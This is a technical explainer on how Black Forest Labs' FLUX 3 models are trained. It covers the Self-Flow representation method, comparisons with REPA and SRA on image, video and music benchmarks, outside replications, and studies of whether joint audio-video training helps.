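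Positive transfer is also possible with separate streams. During training on paired clips, the error in the sound depends partly on the information the video stream sends to the audio stream. Unless the developers freeze the video stream, training therefore adjusts its weights to supply more useful information, such as what a cup is made of. That information might also improve the video. So an experiment showing that learning from sound improves video would not prove that the two need a shared transformer.

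#### Models that also predict language

FLUX 3 reads text but does not write it. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company SenseTime that does both, though it handles only text and images. The model is trained to predict the next text token, and it writes text one token at a time. It generates images by flow matching.

SenseNova U1.5 works without a separate autoencoder. Two small layers turn each square of 32 by 32 pixels into one token, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 1,024 tokens, where the FLUX.2 autoencoder would give 4,096. The shorter sequence saves computation but leaves the last stage more to fill in, because it must produce 3,072 colour values from each token. The previous version of SenseNova filled in every square independently, which made seams more visible at high resolution. In U1.5, neighbouring squares exchange information before the model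 produces the final pixels.

SenseTime calls the model "native unified", but it has 8.2 billion parameters for understanding and another 8.2 billion for generation. In every layer, each token uses the weights of its own branch, and attention between the branches runs in only one direction. An image being generated can attend to the text and finished images before it, but a mask stops those from attending to the noisy image, which would disturb the model's understanding. Understanding and generation therefore share fewer weights in this model than images and music do in BFL's research network.

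Because the branches are separate, SenseTime could train them at different times. It started with a branch that could already understand text and images, and froze it for 465,000 steps while it trained the generation branch. It then trained both branches together for another 90,500 steps. Later, the team trained specialised versions for aesthetics, lettering, infographics and editing, and trained a single model to imitate all of them. The team didn't train these skills together from the start because the goals can interfere with one another. A team that shares most weights between modalities, as BFL did in its research models, has to manage the same kind of interference inside one network.

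### What "one model" means for FLUX 3

At launch, Black Forest Labs said it builds all of FLUX 3's capabilities from "the same underlying multimodal flow matching model". Strictly, this would mean that a single set of weights generates images and video and controls robots, but it could also mean, more loosely, that several products start from the same training run.

The releases fit the looser reading. *FLUX 3 Video*, Cloudflare's guide for programmers who use the video model through the company, covers making clips from text, images or an existing clip. It describes a setting for sound but no mode for still images. The two open models, FLUX 3 Image Klein and FLUX 3 Action, differ in size, so they cannot be the same set of weights. In December, Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3.1 Image without a matching video update. It also licenses FLUX weights to companies that want to train them further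 on their own products or visual style, which creates more versions.

This is compatible with BFL's argument, because what a network learned from video and sound could remain useful after further training on images alone, even if that training weakened its ability to make video. But "one model" would then refer to the products' shared origin, and a customer using FLUX 3 Image may be running a network that can no longer generate video.

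How much Klein inherited is harder to judge. Black Forest Labs (BFL) says that Klein "builds on FLUX 3's shared learnings across images, video and audio", which could describe several procedures. BFL may have shrunk a larger multimodal network, or trained a small one on all three modalities from the start. It may also have trained a small image model to imitate the larger model's pictures, in which case Klein never processed any sound itself. BFL's claim that video and audio improve still images would mean something different in each case.

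Klein also depends on networks outside the shared transformer. According to NVIDIA (2026), which helped speed up the model, it consists of a transformer that generates images, an autoencoder, and a language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, that processes the prompt. The text, the image in progress and any reference images go through separate streams before joint attention combines them. BFL's figure of 5.6 billion parameters excludes the language model's roughly 4 billion. Another component rewrites short requests as detailed captions. The release notes collected by Releasebot list it as a requirement, although users can substitute their own language model.

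Much of Klein's ability to interpret a sentence therefore comes from models trained mainly on language, which are separate from the network that learned from pictures. BFL plans to add language prediction to its next generation, which would build some of that ability into the network itself. FLUX would then be more like SenseNova-U1.5, and BFL would have to decide, as SenseTime did, how many weights to share between processing text and generating images.

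### What BFL has not disclosed

BFL has not disclosed the size of the full FLUX 3 model, the names of its autoencoders or their compression rates. Without the compression rates, nobody outside the company can work out how many tokens a clip takes. The full model's size can't be inferred from Klein or FLUX 3 Action, because developers can make a derived model smaller or larger than its source. BFL also has not named the language model that processes prompts for FLUX 3 Video. It is not necessarily the one Klein uses, since FLUX.2 used a different one, from Mistral.

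It is also unknown how much of the network the three modalities share. BFL's diagram, which The Decoder reproduced, is equally consistent with a network that uses the same weights for images, video and audio in every layer, as the research models do, and with one that gives each modality some layers of its own inside the transformer. Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview* describes FLUX 3 as a diffusion transformer, but this barely narrows the possibilities, because LTX-2 and Ovi are diffusion transformers too.

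BFL has not said how often each modality appeared during training, how heavily its errors counted, or whether one batch could contain several modalities. For the argument about one underlying reality, the most important unpublished number is how much of the training paired a video with its own soundtrack, because FLUX 3 could have learned directly which sound belongs to which event only from such clips.

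## How Self-Flow trains a flow model to build better representations

The flow-matching objective does not directly train a network to build good representations. Self-Flow adds a second task that does, and it works the same way for images, video and audio. Chefer and colleagues first tested it on networks that each learned a single modality, so the gains in those tests cannot have come from mixing modalities.

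### What denoising leaves out

In plain flow matching, every token of an input, such as a patch of an image, carries the same amount of noise. At low noise levels, a patch still shows most of its content, and the network can restore the rest from nearby patches. For example, it can continue an edge from one patch into the next, or match a bit of sky to the sky around it. Chefer and colleagues argue that such local correlations are often enough to remove the noise, so training does little to make the network learn what the whole picture shows, such as a dog.

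A linear probe measures how much a flow model has learned about the objects in images. Researchers freeze the model, take the features from one layer, and train a single linear layer to identify the object in each image from those features. High accuracy means the features encode the object's identity in a form that a linear layer can read.

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, probed SiT-XL, a 675-million-parameter flow transformer that generates pictures in the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection. The probe's accuracy rose until about layer 20 of 28, then fell as the last layers shifted to representing fine detail. Even after seven million training steps, accuracy was still well below that of DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from unlabelled pictures and cannot generate any.

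### REPA borrows features from an image encoder

Yu and colleagues proposed to copy what DINOv2 had learned. In their method, REPA, the frozen encoder receives the clean image while the flow model receives the noisy version. A small extra network, the projection head, converts the flow model's features at layer 8 into DINOv2's format. Training then rewards similarity between the two, patch by patch:

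L = L_gen − λ · (average similarity)

L_gen is the usual velocity error, and λ, typically 0.5, sets the weight of the similarity term. After training, the developers discard the encoder and the projection head, so these add no computation to generation.

REPA made training much faster. SiT-XL with REPA reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps, while the same model without REPA needed 7 million steps to reach 8.3.

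FID, the most common score for image generators, is a Fréchet distance. It compares generated and real images as two groups, using features from a fixed recognition network. With only one feature it would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' averages and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. If the feature averages 10 in real images with a standard deviation of 2, and 9 in generated ones with a standard deviation of 3, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better. FVD for video and FAD for audio apply the same calculation to features from other networks. All of them describe groups, so a model with a good score can still produce some terrible pictures, and scores from different datasets are not comparable.

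#### Stronger encoders, worse pictures

Chefer and colleagues tried four encoders of the DINO family in REPA and found that stronger encoders helped the flow model less. The smallest and weakest, DINOv2-B, gave the best FID, and the strongest, DINOv3-H+, gave the worst. They concluded that a fixed outside representation becomes a bottleneck, because the generator has to fit features designed for another purpose.

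The original REPA experiments only partly agree. Yu and colleagues found that better encoder families produced better pictures. A SiT model of 458 million parameters scored 12.5 with MAE, an older encoder, and about 10 with DINOv2, where lower is better. Within the DINOv2 family, size made almost no difference, with scores of 9.7, 10.0 and 9.8 from smallest to largest. The team suspected this was because the smaller versions had learned by imitating the largest.

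BFL's result may not count against outside encoders in general. A later study of REPA, summarised in *AG-REPA* (2026), found that alignment works more by passing on an image's spatial structure, or which parts belong together, than by passing on its overall meaning. An encoder can get better at naming objects without getting better at capturing that structure. On that reading, BFL's team ranked the encoders by an ability that matters less for alignment.

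#### Video and audio encoders

For a model meant to cover several modalities, the results outside still images matter more. In BFL's video tests, plain flow matching scored an FVD of 50.95. Aligning the model with V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained on video, worsened the score to 53.55, and aligning it with Depth Anything 3, which estimates distances, worsened it to 51.52. DINOv2, which learned only from still images, improved it to 49.59, though the quality of individual frames fell slightly. Chefer and colleagues suggest that motion is harder to learn than layout, so a mismatch between the encoder's training objective and the generator's does more harm.

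*Motif-Video 2B* (2026), a report on another video generator, gives a more specific reason. Its developers aligned their model with V-JEPA only early in training. They found that V-JEPA 2.0 captures overall motion well, but its patch-by-patch features are less spatially coherent than this use requires. They stopped early because, they say, alignment helps while the generator's own features are still unstructured but holds the generator back once its features surpass the encoder's. BFL compared Self-Flow with standard REPA, which keeps the alignment on throughout training, so a version of REPA that stops in time might narrow the gap with Self-Flow.

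For audio, the team aligned its model with MERT, an encoder for music. Black Forest Labs writes on its project page that this brought no benefit over plain flow matching. That is true of the first of the paper's three audio scores, where the two methods tie. The aligned model did slightly better on the other two, at 0.1677 against 0.1695 and 0.1040 against 0.1059, so the paper's claim elsewhere that REPA "degrades audio generation" is too strong.

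*HunyuanVideo-Foley* (2025), which introduced another team's model for adding sound effects to video, reports that aligning the model with a pretrained audio encoder markedly improved fidelity and relevance. So outside encoders can help with sound, but the developer has to find the right one for each task, and BFL's failures show that the obvious choice may be wrong.

### A model as its own teacher

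An earlier method than Self-Flow, Self-Representation Alignment (SRA), also did without the outside encoder. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *No Other Representation Component Is Needed*. They observed that a flow model's features improve with depth, up to a point, and as the noise decreases. Its deeper layers, given a cleaner input, can therefore teach its earlier layers.

The teacher is a second copy of the network. No error signal ever trains it directly. Instead, after each step, the program moves its weights slightly towards those of the network in training, the student:

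teacher ← 0.9999 · teacher + 0.0001 · student

The teacher is thus a running average of the student over roughly the last ten thousand steps. In SRA it receives the same image as the student, but with up to 0.2 less noise on a scale from 0 to 1. After 400,000 steps, a small SiT model scored an FID of 33.02 without SRA and 29.10 with it. The improvement depends on the asymmetry between the two copies. Matching layer 3 of the student with layer 3 of the teacher, instead of layer 8, worsened the score to 37.08.

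SRA remained behind REPA on ImageNet. Chefer and colleagues think this is because SRA depends on whatever features plain flow matching produces. They kept SRA's averaged teacher and two depths but changed the noise.

### Self-Flow, step by step

1. The program draws two noise levels, t and s, from the same distribution.
2. It picks a random subset of the tokens. These get level s, and all the others get level t. The subset contains about 25% of the tokens for images, 50% for audio and 10% for video.
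3. The student receives this mixed input, together with the noise level of every token. An ordinary flow model needs only one level for the whole input, so this requires a small change to the network.
4. The teacher receives the same data and the same noise, but with every token at the lower of the two levels.
5. The student predicts the velocity of every token, as in plain flow matching.
6. A projection head converts the student's features, from about 30% of the way through the network, into a prediction of the teacher's features from about 70% of the way through.
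7. The program updates the student to reduce both errors, then moves the teacher slightly towards it.

The second error uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

L_rep = −(average cosine similarity between the student's prediction and the teacher's features)

The full objective is

L = L_gen + γ · L_rep

with γ = 0.8 in BFL's main experiments. A network could satisfy L_rep trivially by giving every input the same features. But its later layers need informative features to predict the velocities, so L_gen works against this.

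#### An example with four tokens

Take an input of four tokens, each a single number. All four are patches of one evenly coloured surface, so they share the value 2, and to keep the sums simple the noise is −1 for each. The two levels are 0.8 and 0.3, and the program gives the higher one to the third token. That token becomes

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4

and each of the others becomes

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1

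The student receives 1.1, 1.1, −0.4, 1.1, and the teacher receives 1.1 four times. The correct velocity is −1 − 2 = −3 for every token.

Now suppose that surfaces in the training data have the value 2 or −2 equally often. The third token's value of −0.4 could come from 2 with noise of −1, or from −2 with noise of 0, and noise of 0 is more likely. A network given only this token would put the chance of −2, the wrong value, at about 62%, and its best velocity prediction would be about 0.1, far from the correct −3. The other tokens show that the value is almost certainly 2, because 1.1 could come from −2 only with noise of 8.3, which practically never occurs. To predict the third token's velocity correctly, the student has to use the neighbouring tokens and detect that they belong to the same surface.

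The feature task also makes the student use context. The teacher computes the third token's features from the cleaner value 1.1, so the student has to infer from context what it would have computed from that value. Suppose it predicts (3, 4) and the teacher's features are (4, 3). The cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. With a squared velocity error of 0.25, this token's loss is 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.96 ≈ −0.52. A negative loss is harmless because training only tries to lower it.

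#### Why only two levels

Chefer and colleagues tried mixing noise more drastically, either by hiding some tokens completely or by giving each token its own noise level. Both methods produced much worse pictures than plain flow matching. When a model generates, all its tokens are equally noisy at each step, and a network that has rarely been trained on such inputs handles them badly. With two levels, large groups of tokens still share one level, and each token gets every noise level as often as in plain flow matching. Two-level noise slightly improved the pictures even without the feature task.

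### Results on one modality at a time

Chefer and colleagues compared Self-Flow with plain flow matching, SRA and REPA. Every score in the table is a Fréchet distance.

| Task | Parameters and data | Steps | Plain flow matching | SRA | REPA | Self-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images by category (FID) | 675 million; 1.28 million ImageNet images | 4 million (plain: 7 million) | 8.3 | 7.27 | 5.89 | 5.70 |
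| Images from text (FID) | 625 million; 20 million images | 1 million | 4.08 | 3.70 | 3.92 | 3.61 |
| Video from text (FVD) | 625 million; 6 million videos | 600,000 | 50.95 | 49.75 | 49.59 | 47.81 |
| Music from text (FAD) | 625 million; 1 million ten-second clips | 350,000 | 148.87 | 147.22 | 148.88 | 145.65 |

REPA uses DINOv2 for images and video here, and MERT for music.

ImageNet is the hardest test for Self-Flow, because DINOv2's own training data included ImageNet and many similar pictures. The result is also the least decisive. Self-Flow overtook REPA only after about three million steps, and REPA kept a small lead on two other measures, one of which reflects variety. The final FID gap of 0.19 is also narrow. Chefer and colleagues chose image categories at random, and they cite earlier work which found that generating equal numbers of images per category lowers FID by 0.1.

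With text prompts, Self-Flow outperformed REPA from early in training and reached the same quality about 2.8 times faster. It also scored better on a Fréchet distance computed from DINOv2 features (167.98 against 173.35, where lower is better), even though REPA trains the model to match those same features. Self-Flow's advantage is therefore unlikely to depend on which network is used to measure it.

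Self-Flow's advantage over every alternative is clearest in video. Its FVD is 6% lower than plain flow matching's and nearly two points lower than REPA's. The clips were only 45 frames long and 192 pixels high.

The music gains are smaller, between 2% and 6% depending on the score, and the comparison gave Self-Flow a slight advantage. Chefer and colleagues tried several settings for each method and picked those that ranked best on the three scores they report. Self-Flow had more chances to do well because it had an extra setting, the share of tokens in the subset, with four values to choose from. Still, they show that it compared favourably over most of the settings they tried.

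SRA also uses the model as its own teacher but without mixed noise, so the SRA column helps to separate the effects of the two. For images from text, SRA achieves 0.38 of the 0.47 points that Self-Flow gains over plain flow matching, or about 80%. The share is about half for music and just under 40% for video and ImageNet, although the plain ImageNet model trained for longer. Mixed noise, which is BFL's own contribution, therefore accounts for most of the gain in video, which dominates FLUX 3's training.

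After two million steps, Self-Flow clearly raised the accuracy of linear probes on ImageNet in the early and middle layers. This shows that the representations improved, which better scores alone would not show.

### Larger models and missing parts

The team trained text-to-image models of 290 million, 420 million, 625 million and 1 billion parameters to see whether the advantage persists in larger networks. Self-Flow's lead over REPA grew with each increase in size, and the Self-Flow model with 625 million parameters beat the REPA model with 1 billion. This fits the idea that a fixed encoder limits a generator as it grows, while a teacher made from the generator improves along with it. Jiang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern during training in their SRA experiments, where REPA's gains levelled off after about 200 passes through ImageNet while SRA's continued.

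A model with a billion parameters is still small next to FLUX 3 Action, which has 7 billion. The team also trained a multimodal Self-Flow model with 4 billion parameters, but compared it with plain flow matching only through sample images and videos, without scores.

Chefer and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method one at a time, using ImageNet:

- Without the feature task, FID worsened by more than 4 points, the largest loss of all.
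- Without the mixed noise, but with the feature task, it worsened by more than 1 point.
- When the second noise level could be at most 0.2 below the first, the result was almost as bad as with no mixing. SRA uses the same range for the difference between student and teacher.
- With a different error measure in place of cosine similarity, the features grew larger and larger and training became unstable.

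The choice of layers matters less. Moving the student's layer from 8 to 4 or 12 changed little. Using a shallow teacher layer made results worse because meaningful features have not yet formed there. A deep student layer also made them worse because it interfered with the work on fine detail.

### What Self-Flow costs

Every training step needs an extra forward pass through the teacher, which is as large as the student. A normal step consists of a forward pass, which computes the predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes roughly twice as much computation. The extra pass therefore adds about a third to the total. REPA also adds a forward pass, but through DINOv2-B, which has only 86 million parameters.

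By this rough count, four million steps with REPA take as much computation as 3.1 million steps with Self-Flow, so for the same amount of computation the two methods are close to a tie on ImageNet. With text prompts, Self-Flow's speed-up of 2.8 times easily makes up for the extra pass. Generation takes the same amount of computation with either method.

Self-Flow also needs tuning. The distribution from which the program draws t and s now also determines how different the two groups of tokens are. In the text-to-image test, drawing the levels evenly from the whole range worked better than favouring the middle and higher ones. REPA benefited from the change too, but Self-Flow benefited considerably more, so a poor choice would hide much of its advantage. Chefer and colleagues say that a schedule suited to plain flow matching usually works well for Self-Flow too. The best share of tokens in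 the subset also differs between modalities, and a developer who adds a new modality has to find the right share by experiment.

### Do clean tokens really help noisy ones?

Jiang, Wang and colleagues, who developed SRA, doubt BFL's explanation. *From SRA to Self-Flow* (2026) proposes that two-level noise works as data augmentation, which means getting more training examples from the same data by varying it. A picture with two noise levels is a new variation, and the network may benefit from the variety without using clean tokens to interpret noisy ones.

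To test this, they kept the two noise levels but blocked attention between the groups, so a noisy token could draw only on other noisy tokens. If BFL's explanation were right, blocking attention should have removed the benefit. They used a small SiT model on ImageNet, with a quarter of the tokens in one group. After 800,000 steps, the FID was 25.19 with normal attention and 25.06 with blocked attention, compared with 26.34 for a model with a single noise level.

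However, blocking attention also splits each picture into two partial views, which helps even when all tokens are equally noisy. In the same experiments, it improved the single-level model's score from 26.34 to 25.81. That improvement could hide a loss from cutting off the clean tokens, so it is fairer to compare how much the second noise level helps with each kind of attention. It improved the score by 1.15 points with normal attention (26.34 − 25.19) and by 0.75 with blocked attention (25.81 − 25.06), about two thirds as much. But after 400,000 steps, the benefit was larger with blocked attention, at 2.56 points against 1.90. Differences this small and inconsistent may be due to chance.

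With larger groups, each holding half the tokens, blocking attention between groups raised the FID from 24.39 to 38.19. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the network training on half-pictures and then having to generate whole ones, rather than to noisy tokens losing access to cleaner ones, as BFL's explanation would suggest. To check, they replaced a quarter of each batch with ordinary whole pictures at a single noise level, and the FID fell to 24.15. This was slightly better than with normal attention, even though no noisy token had access to a cleaner one.

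This is good evidence that most of the improvement in ImageNet pictures does not depend on clean tokens informing noisy ones. But Jiang and colleagues measured only the pictures, not the representations, which a robot controller depends on. They also tested only still images, so the result may not carry over to video or sound. Their version may also differ slightly from BFL's. In their formulas the smaller group of tokens always gets the higher noise level, while in BFL's it can get either. If their program follows the formulas, and the levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average noise per token is about 0.42 instead of 0.5.

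For FLUX 3, the dispute is mainly about why Self-Flow works, and the method could improve the product under either explanation. The idea that the task forces a network to learn how the parts of a scene relate would support BFL's larger case for world models, but there is less evidence for it than for the scores.

### Replication and rival methods

*From SRA to Self-Flow* is also the closest thing to an outside replication. It confirms that Self-Flow beats SRA, but not that it beats REPA. Chefer and colleagues published only scores without guidance. Guidance is a common technique that pushes each sample harder towards its prompt, and most finished products use it. With guidance, Jiang and colleagues list an FID of 1.42 for REPA, 1.47 for Self-Flow and 1.58 for SRA. At the higher resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, the scores are 2.08, 2.12 and 2.17, in the same order. These gaps are tiny, and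 REPA's lead again comes on the dataset that suits its encoder best.

Nobody outside BFL can repeat the text-to-image and video tests exactly, because the company built its own datasets for them. Chefer and colleagues released a trained ImageNet model and the code to generate pictures with it, which is enough to check the score of 5.70, but they did not release the training code. The paper passed peer review for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

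On ImageNet, methods that use pretrained encoders more heavily than REPA are well ahead of both REPA and Self-Flow. One of them, REG, has the generator produce an extra token that summarises the image along with the picture itself. *Semantic State Reading for Joint Image-Semantic Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports an unguided FID of 4.86 for REG on SiT-XL after 200,000 steps, while Self-Flow's 5.70 took twenty times as much training. BFL's paper cites REG, which dates from 2025, but does not include it in the comparison. Self-Flow therefore beats REPA, but not the best available method that uses an outside encoder.

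Another approach drops the usual autoencoder and generates directly in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder. *DiffusionBench* (2026), a comparison of image generators, lists an unguided FID of 2.14 for one such model, which uses DINOv2 features. Developers of image generators can combine Self-Flow with this approach. When Chefer and colleagues added it to such a model, the FID improved from 3.24 to 2.95 after a million steps. The case for using Self-Flow alone is strongest where no suitable encoder exists, as with video in BFL's tests.

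Newer methods also aim to learn without an outside teacher. *RepFlow* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate encoder alongside the generator. The encoder receives a clean image with parts missing and learns to predict the generator's internal features. Its own features then guide the generator. On ImageNet without category labels, this lowered the FID of a SiT model from 32.83 to 19.43. The encoder's linear-probe accuracy reached 68%, compared with 58% for the best features of the plain generator. A robot controller could use the encoder's clean, stable features without choosing a layer and a noise level, but this requires training a second network.

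In *From Pixels, Without Pre-training*, Balmaseda, Lin and Yang (2026) also remove the autoencoder, which Self-Flow still needs. Their single network, SCION, learns directly from pixels to recognise altered copies of the same picture and to generate pictures from the resulting summaries. Without labels or any pretrained part, it reached an FID of 8.92, compared with 46.44 for a network of the same design aligned with DINOv2. RepFlow and SCION have results only for ImageNet so far, while BFL has also tested Self-Flow on video and sound.

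## Experiments comparing joint training with separate training

The training chart in Black Forest Labs' launch announcement compares Self-Flow with plain flow matching. One half shows the Fréchet distance for each modality, scaled so that plain flow matching is 100. The other half shows a robot controller's success rate on manipulation tasks as training progressed. Neither half includes a model trained on only one modality, so the chart doesn't compare joint training with separate training.

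The scale also doesn't show how good the models are. In the Self-Flow paper, two models of the same size were trained on all three modalities with plain flow matching, and differed only in how heavily training weighted each modality's errors. One had a video FVD of 62.7 and the other had 116, but both would be at 100 on a chart like BFL's.

### Five mixed runs

Chefer and colleagues chose five sets of error weights and trained two models with each set, one with plain flow matching and one with Self-Flow. Each pair in the table lists the plain flow matching score first and the Self-Flow score second. Lower scores are better.

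| Weights (images / video / audio) | Images (FID) | Video (FVD) | Audio (FAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.196 / 0.079 / 0.725 | 3.07 → 2.99 | 116 → 112 | 153.9 → 149.1 |
| 0.308 / 0.123 / 0.569 | 2.83 → 2.74 | 101 → 96.7 | 156.4 → 152.6 |
| 0.067 / 0.319 / 0.614 | 4.04 → 3.69 | 72.9 → 66.3 | 153.0 → 149.8 |
| 0.105 / 0.506 / 0.389 | 3.51 → 3.25 | 64.8 → 61.0 | 155.4 → 154.2 |
| 0.131 / 0.628 / 0.241 | 3.35 → 3.19 | 62.7 → 58.0 | 160.1 → 157.4 |

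Self-Flow did better in every comparison here and on three further measures, one for single video frames and two for audio. Across all 30 comparisons, its gains ranged from 0.2% to 9.6%. This is good evidence that Self-Flow still works when one network learns three modalities.

For video, though, the weights mattered far more than the method. The FVD of the Self-Flow models ranges from 58 to 112, while switching from plain flow matching to Self-Flow never improved it by more than about 9%. Without exception, the Self-Flow models scored better on a modality the more heavily training counted errors in it. Chefer and colleagues write that modelling capacity "has to be split among the modalities".

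Joint training could still produce an overall gain despite this competition, but the table doesn't show whether it does. If a video-only model of the same size, trained on the same clips, had an FVD of 120, all five Self-Flow models would beat it. If it had an FVD of 50, all five would do worse.

It also doesn't show whether the limit comes from the size of the network or the length of training. With a low video weight, each video batch changes the shared parameters less, so the model might partly catch up if it trained for longer.

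### Why the single-modality scores are no baseline

The paper's video-only models scored an FVD of 47.8 with Self-Flow and 51.0 with plain flow matching, better than any of the mixed models. This might suggest that joint training harms video.

But the video-only models trained on video for all 600,000 steps. In the mixed runs, 30% of the batches were video, so a mixed model would need two million steps to process as many video batches. Even then, its video errors would count for less, and much of its training would have been on images and music. Any of these differences could cause a gap in FVD.

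For images, the same kind of comparison favors joint training. The text-to-image model trained with Self-Flow had an FID of 3.61, and four of the five mixed Self-Flow models beat it. But the mixed models also had access to 200 million images instead of 20 million, and used the FLUX.2 autoencoder instead of the older one from Stable Diffusion. These advantages could explain the better scores even if training on video and music didn't help.

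### The closest direct test

Chefer and colleagues came closest to testing joint training in an experiment where models generated the rest of a clip, both picture and soundtrack, from its first frame. They started from models trained either on video alone or on images, video and music in a mixed run with a high video weight. They used both plain flow matching and Self-Flow, for a total of four models, and compared the FVD of the generated videos after equal numbers of training videos.

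The mixed start beat the video-only start with both methods. This is the best evidence BFL has published for joint training, but it has three possible explanations besides transfer from sound to picture:

- The mixed model already had trained audio layers, while the video-only model began with random ones. Until these settled, they fed meaningless signals into the layers that also process video.
- The mixed model had learned from still images, which could improve its videos without any contribution from sound.
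- The mixed model had received additional training on images and music, so equal numbers of videos don't mean equal amounts of training.

How the team processed the first frame may add to the advantage of the mixed start. In a related robot experiment, they passed the first frame through the image autoencoder. If they did the same here, the video-only model also had to learn its image layers from scratch.

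A fairer version would first train the new layers with the shared network frozen, then train everything together. It would also include a run that starts from a model trained on images and video but not music, to show which of the added modalities made the difference.

Among the four models, the one trained with Self-Flow from the video-only start beat the one trained with plain flow matching from the mixed start. In this experiment, changing the training method helped more than adding images and music to the first stage of training. This result supports Self-Flow. It also means that when a model uses both Self-Flow and joint training, crediting a gain to joint training is risky.

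### Does learning sound improve the picture?

In *Does Hearing Help Seeing?*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They trained one model to generate video with sound and another to generate video alone, using the same clips and training settings, then judged both on their visuals alone.

The model with sound joins two existing flow models, Wan2.2 with 5 billion parameters for video and TangoFlux for audio. The early layers process picture and sound separately. The later layers pass information between the video and audio tokens, but the two streams keep most of their own weights. The study therefore tests the effect of learning sound, but not of sharing nearly all weights, which BFL's research models do.

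They ran the comparison once on each of two datasets. The smaller had 2,954 two-second training clips, including many of a drumstick hitting different surfaces. The larger had 106,717 five-second clips from YouTube. The physics score comes from an automatic rater trained to judge whether events look physically plausible. Higher is better for both measures in the table.

| Test clips | Physics, video only | Physics, with sound | Image quality, video only | Image quality, with sound |
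|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, all | 4.27 | 4.36 | 59.04 | 59.87 |
| Stick hitting surfaces | 3.82 | 3.94 | 60.39 | 60.78 |
| Larger dataset, all | 4.34 | 4.37 | 59.57 | 58.78 |
| Sound closely tied to events | 3.99 | 4.09 | 60.18 | 60.93 |
| Sound loosely tied to events | 4.43 | 4.44 | 59.68 | 58.45 |

As BFL's argument predicts, physics improved by 2.5% where sound closely follows the action, as when someone chops wood, but by only 0.2% where the two are loosely linked. Motion also became less extreme. The video-only model often moved the stick too wildly and kept landscapes almost still, and training with sound reduced both problems. In one example, the video-only model showed a knife gliding above a sharpening stone, while the model trained with sound made the blade touch the stone.

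But the gains are small, and image quality fell on the larger dataset as a whole. The stick results come from only about 100 test clips, so a difference of 0.12 could be partly due to chance.

The captions are a bigger problem. The joint model received descriptions of both the picture and the sound of each clip, while the video-only model received only the picture description. An automatic captioner wrote the picture descriptions from silent clips, and often described a stick hitting an object as a stick waving in the air. The sound description mentioned the impact, and that text alone could have led the joint model to show the stick making contact.

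The sound descriptions, which the video-only model did not receive, could also explain why the results differed between sounds closely and loosely tied to the picture. A phrase such as "snapping sounds" gives the most information about the picture when a visible event makes the noise. Wu and colleagues would have to give the video-only model the same descriptions to rule out this explanation.

The prediction error gives less support to the idea that training on sound improves video. On clips held out from training, the video-only model's error on the video was lower than the joint model's by less than 0.01, even though the joint model could also use the soundtrack. Wu and colleagues reply that a slightly lower error need not mean better videos, which is fair, since plausible contact between objects may affect few of the numbers in a clip. But if the network had learned a great deal from sound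 about how objects move, some of that knowledge should have made the video easier to predict.

#### A gain that depends on alignment

Every token carries a code for its position in time. The two original models used different time scales, so an audio token and a video token with the same code could belong to different moments. Wu and colleagues rescaled the audio codes so that audio and video tokens from the same moment had the same code.

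Without this change, adding sound made the video worse. On the smaller dataset, the joint model scored 57.76 for image quality and 4.22 for physics, below the video-only model's 59.04 and 4.27. With the change, it beat the video-only model on both, but at the expense of audio, as the score for how well the sound fitted its description fell from 44.46 to 38.75.

The order of training may explain part of this. Both original models had already learned their own time codes, and changing a model's codes makes it partly relearn its task. A network that trains on all modalities from the beginning, as BFL says FLUX 3 did, could learn a common time scale without having to relearn anything.

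#### Sound follows picture more than picture follows sound

BFL argues that learning the modalities together lets each constrain the others. *Beyond Co-Generation* (2026) tests whether this happens in JavisDiT++, an existing model that generates picture and sound together. It measures how far each modality followed details that applied to the other. Audio followed video at a rate of 70% relative to a reference case with detailed descriptions of both, while video followed audio at only 26%.

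Generating video and audio together had therefore not made them influence each other equally. Further training with the usual flow-matching objective helped only marginally. The team then added JointREPA, which aligns the model's internal features with those of outside encoders, both within each modality and between them. This raised the rate at which video followed audio to 47%, and the rate at which audio followed video to 75%.

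JavisDiT++ is a different model from FLUX 3, and Self-Flow might encourage a more equal exchange between picture and sound. The result is still a reason to test separately how much sound affects the picture, because a well-synchronised clip may come from a model in which the picture determines the sound but is barely affected by it.

### Joint generators against chains of specialists

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared finished products in *VABench*. They gave 778 text prompts to three models that generate video and sound together: Google's Veo 3 Fast, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Alibaba's Wan 2.5. They gave the same prompts to six chains, each combining one of three video models with one of two audio models. Software rated the results on 15 measures, including lip movements and whether specific details of the prompt appeared.

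The best chain combined Kling 2.5 Turbo for video with MMAudio for sound, and it beat Sora 2 on seven of the 15 measures. Its sound matched the meaning of the picture better (0.293 against 0.238) and fitted the text slightly better. It was also better synchronised, with an estimated offset of 0.56 against 0.72. Two networks that share no weights can thus produce a more coherent clip than a joint model, at least on these measures.

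Sora 2 won on the other eight measures, including speech quality, realism and the details of the prompt. Veo 3 did better still, matching or beating the Kling chain on every measure except artistry. The advantage of joint models was clearest for human sounds. This is consistent with a weakness of generating the video first, which sets the lip movements before any voice exists. But a chain of Seedance and ThinkSound scored higher than Sora 2 for lip movements.

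The gap between joint and separate models narrowed when they started from an image instead of text alone. A chain of Seedance and MMAudio had the highest rating for how well sound and picture fitted together, at 4.918 against Veo 3's 4.906. A starting image leaves less of the scene to invent, so part of the joint models' lead with text may come from better video generation rather than from generating sound and video together.

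Hua and colleagues credit joint training for the joint models' overall lead, and argue that learning sound also improved the models' pictures. The comparison can't show this because the companies used different data, computing power and model sizes, any of which could make one product better than another. The supplement to *VABench* also lists different clip lengths, with ten seconds for Sora 2, eight for Veo 3 and five for the rest. A longer clip leaves more room for the output to depart from the prompt or for the sound to drift.

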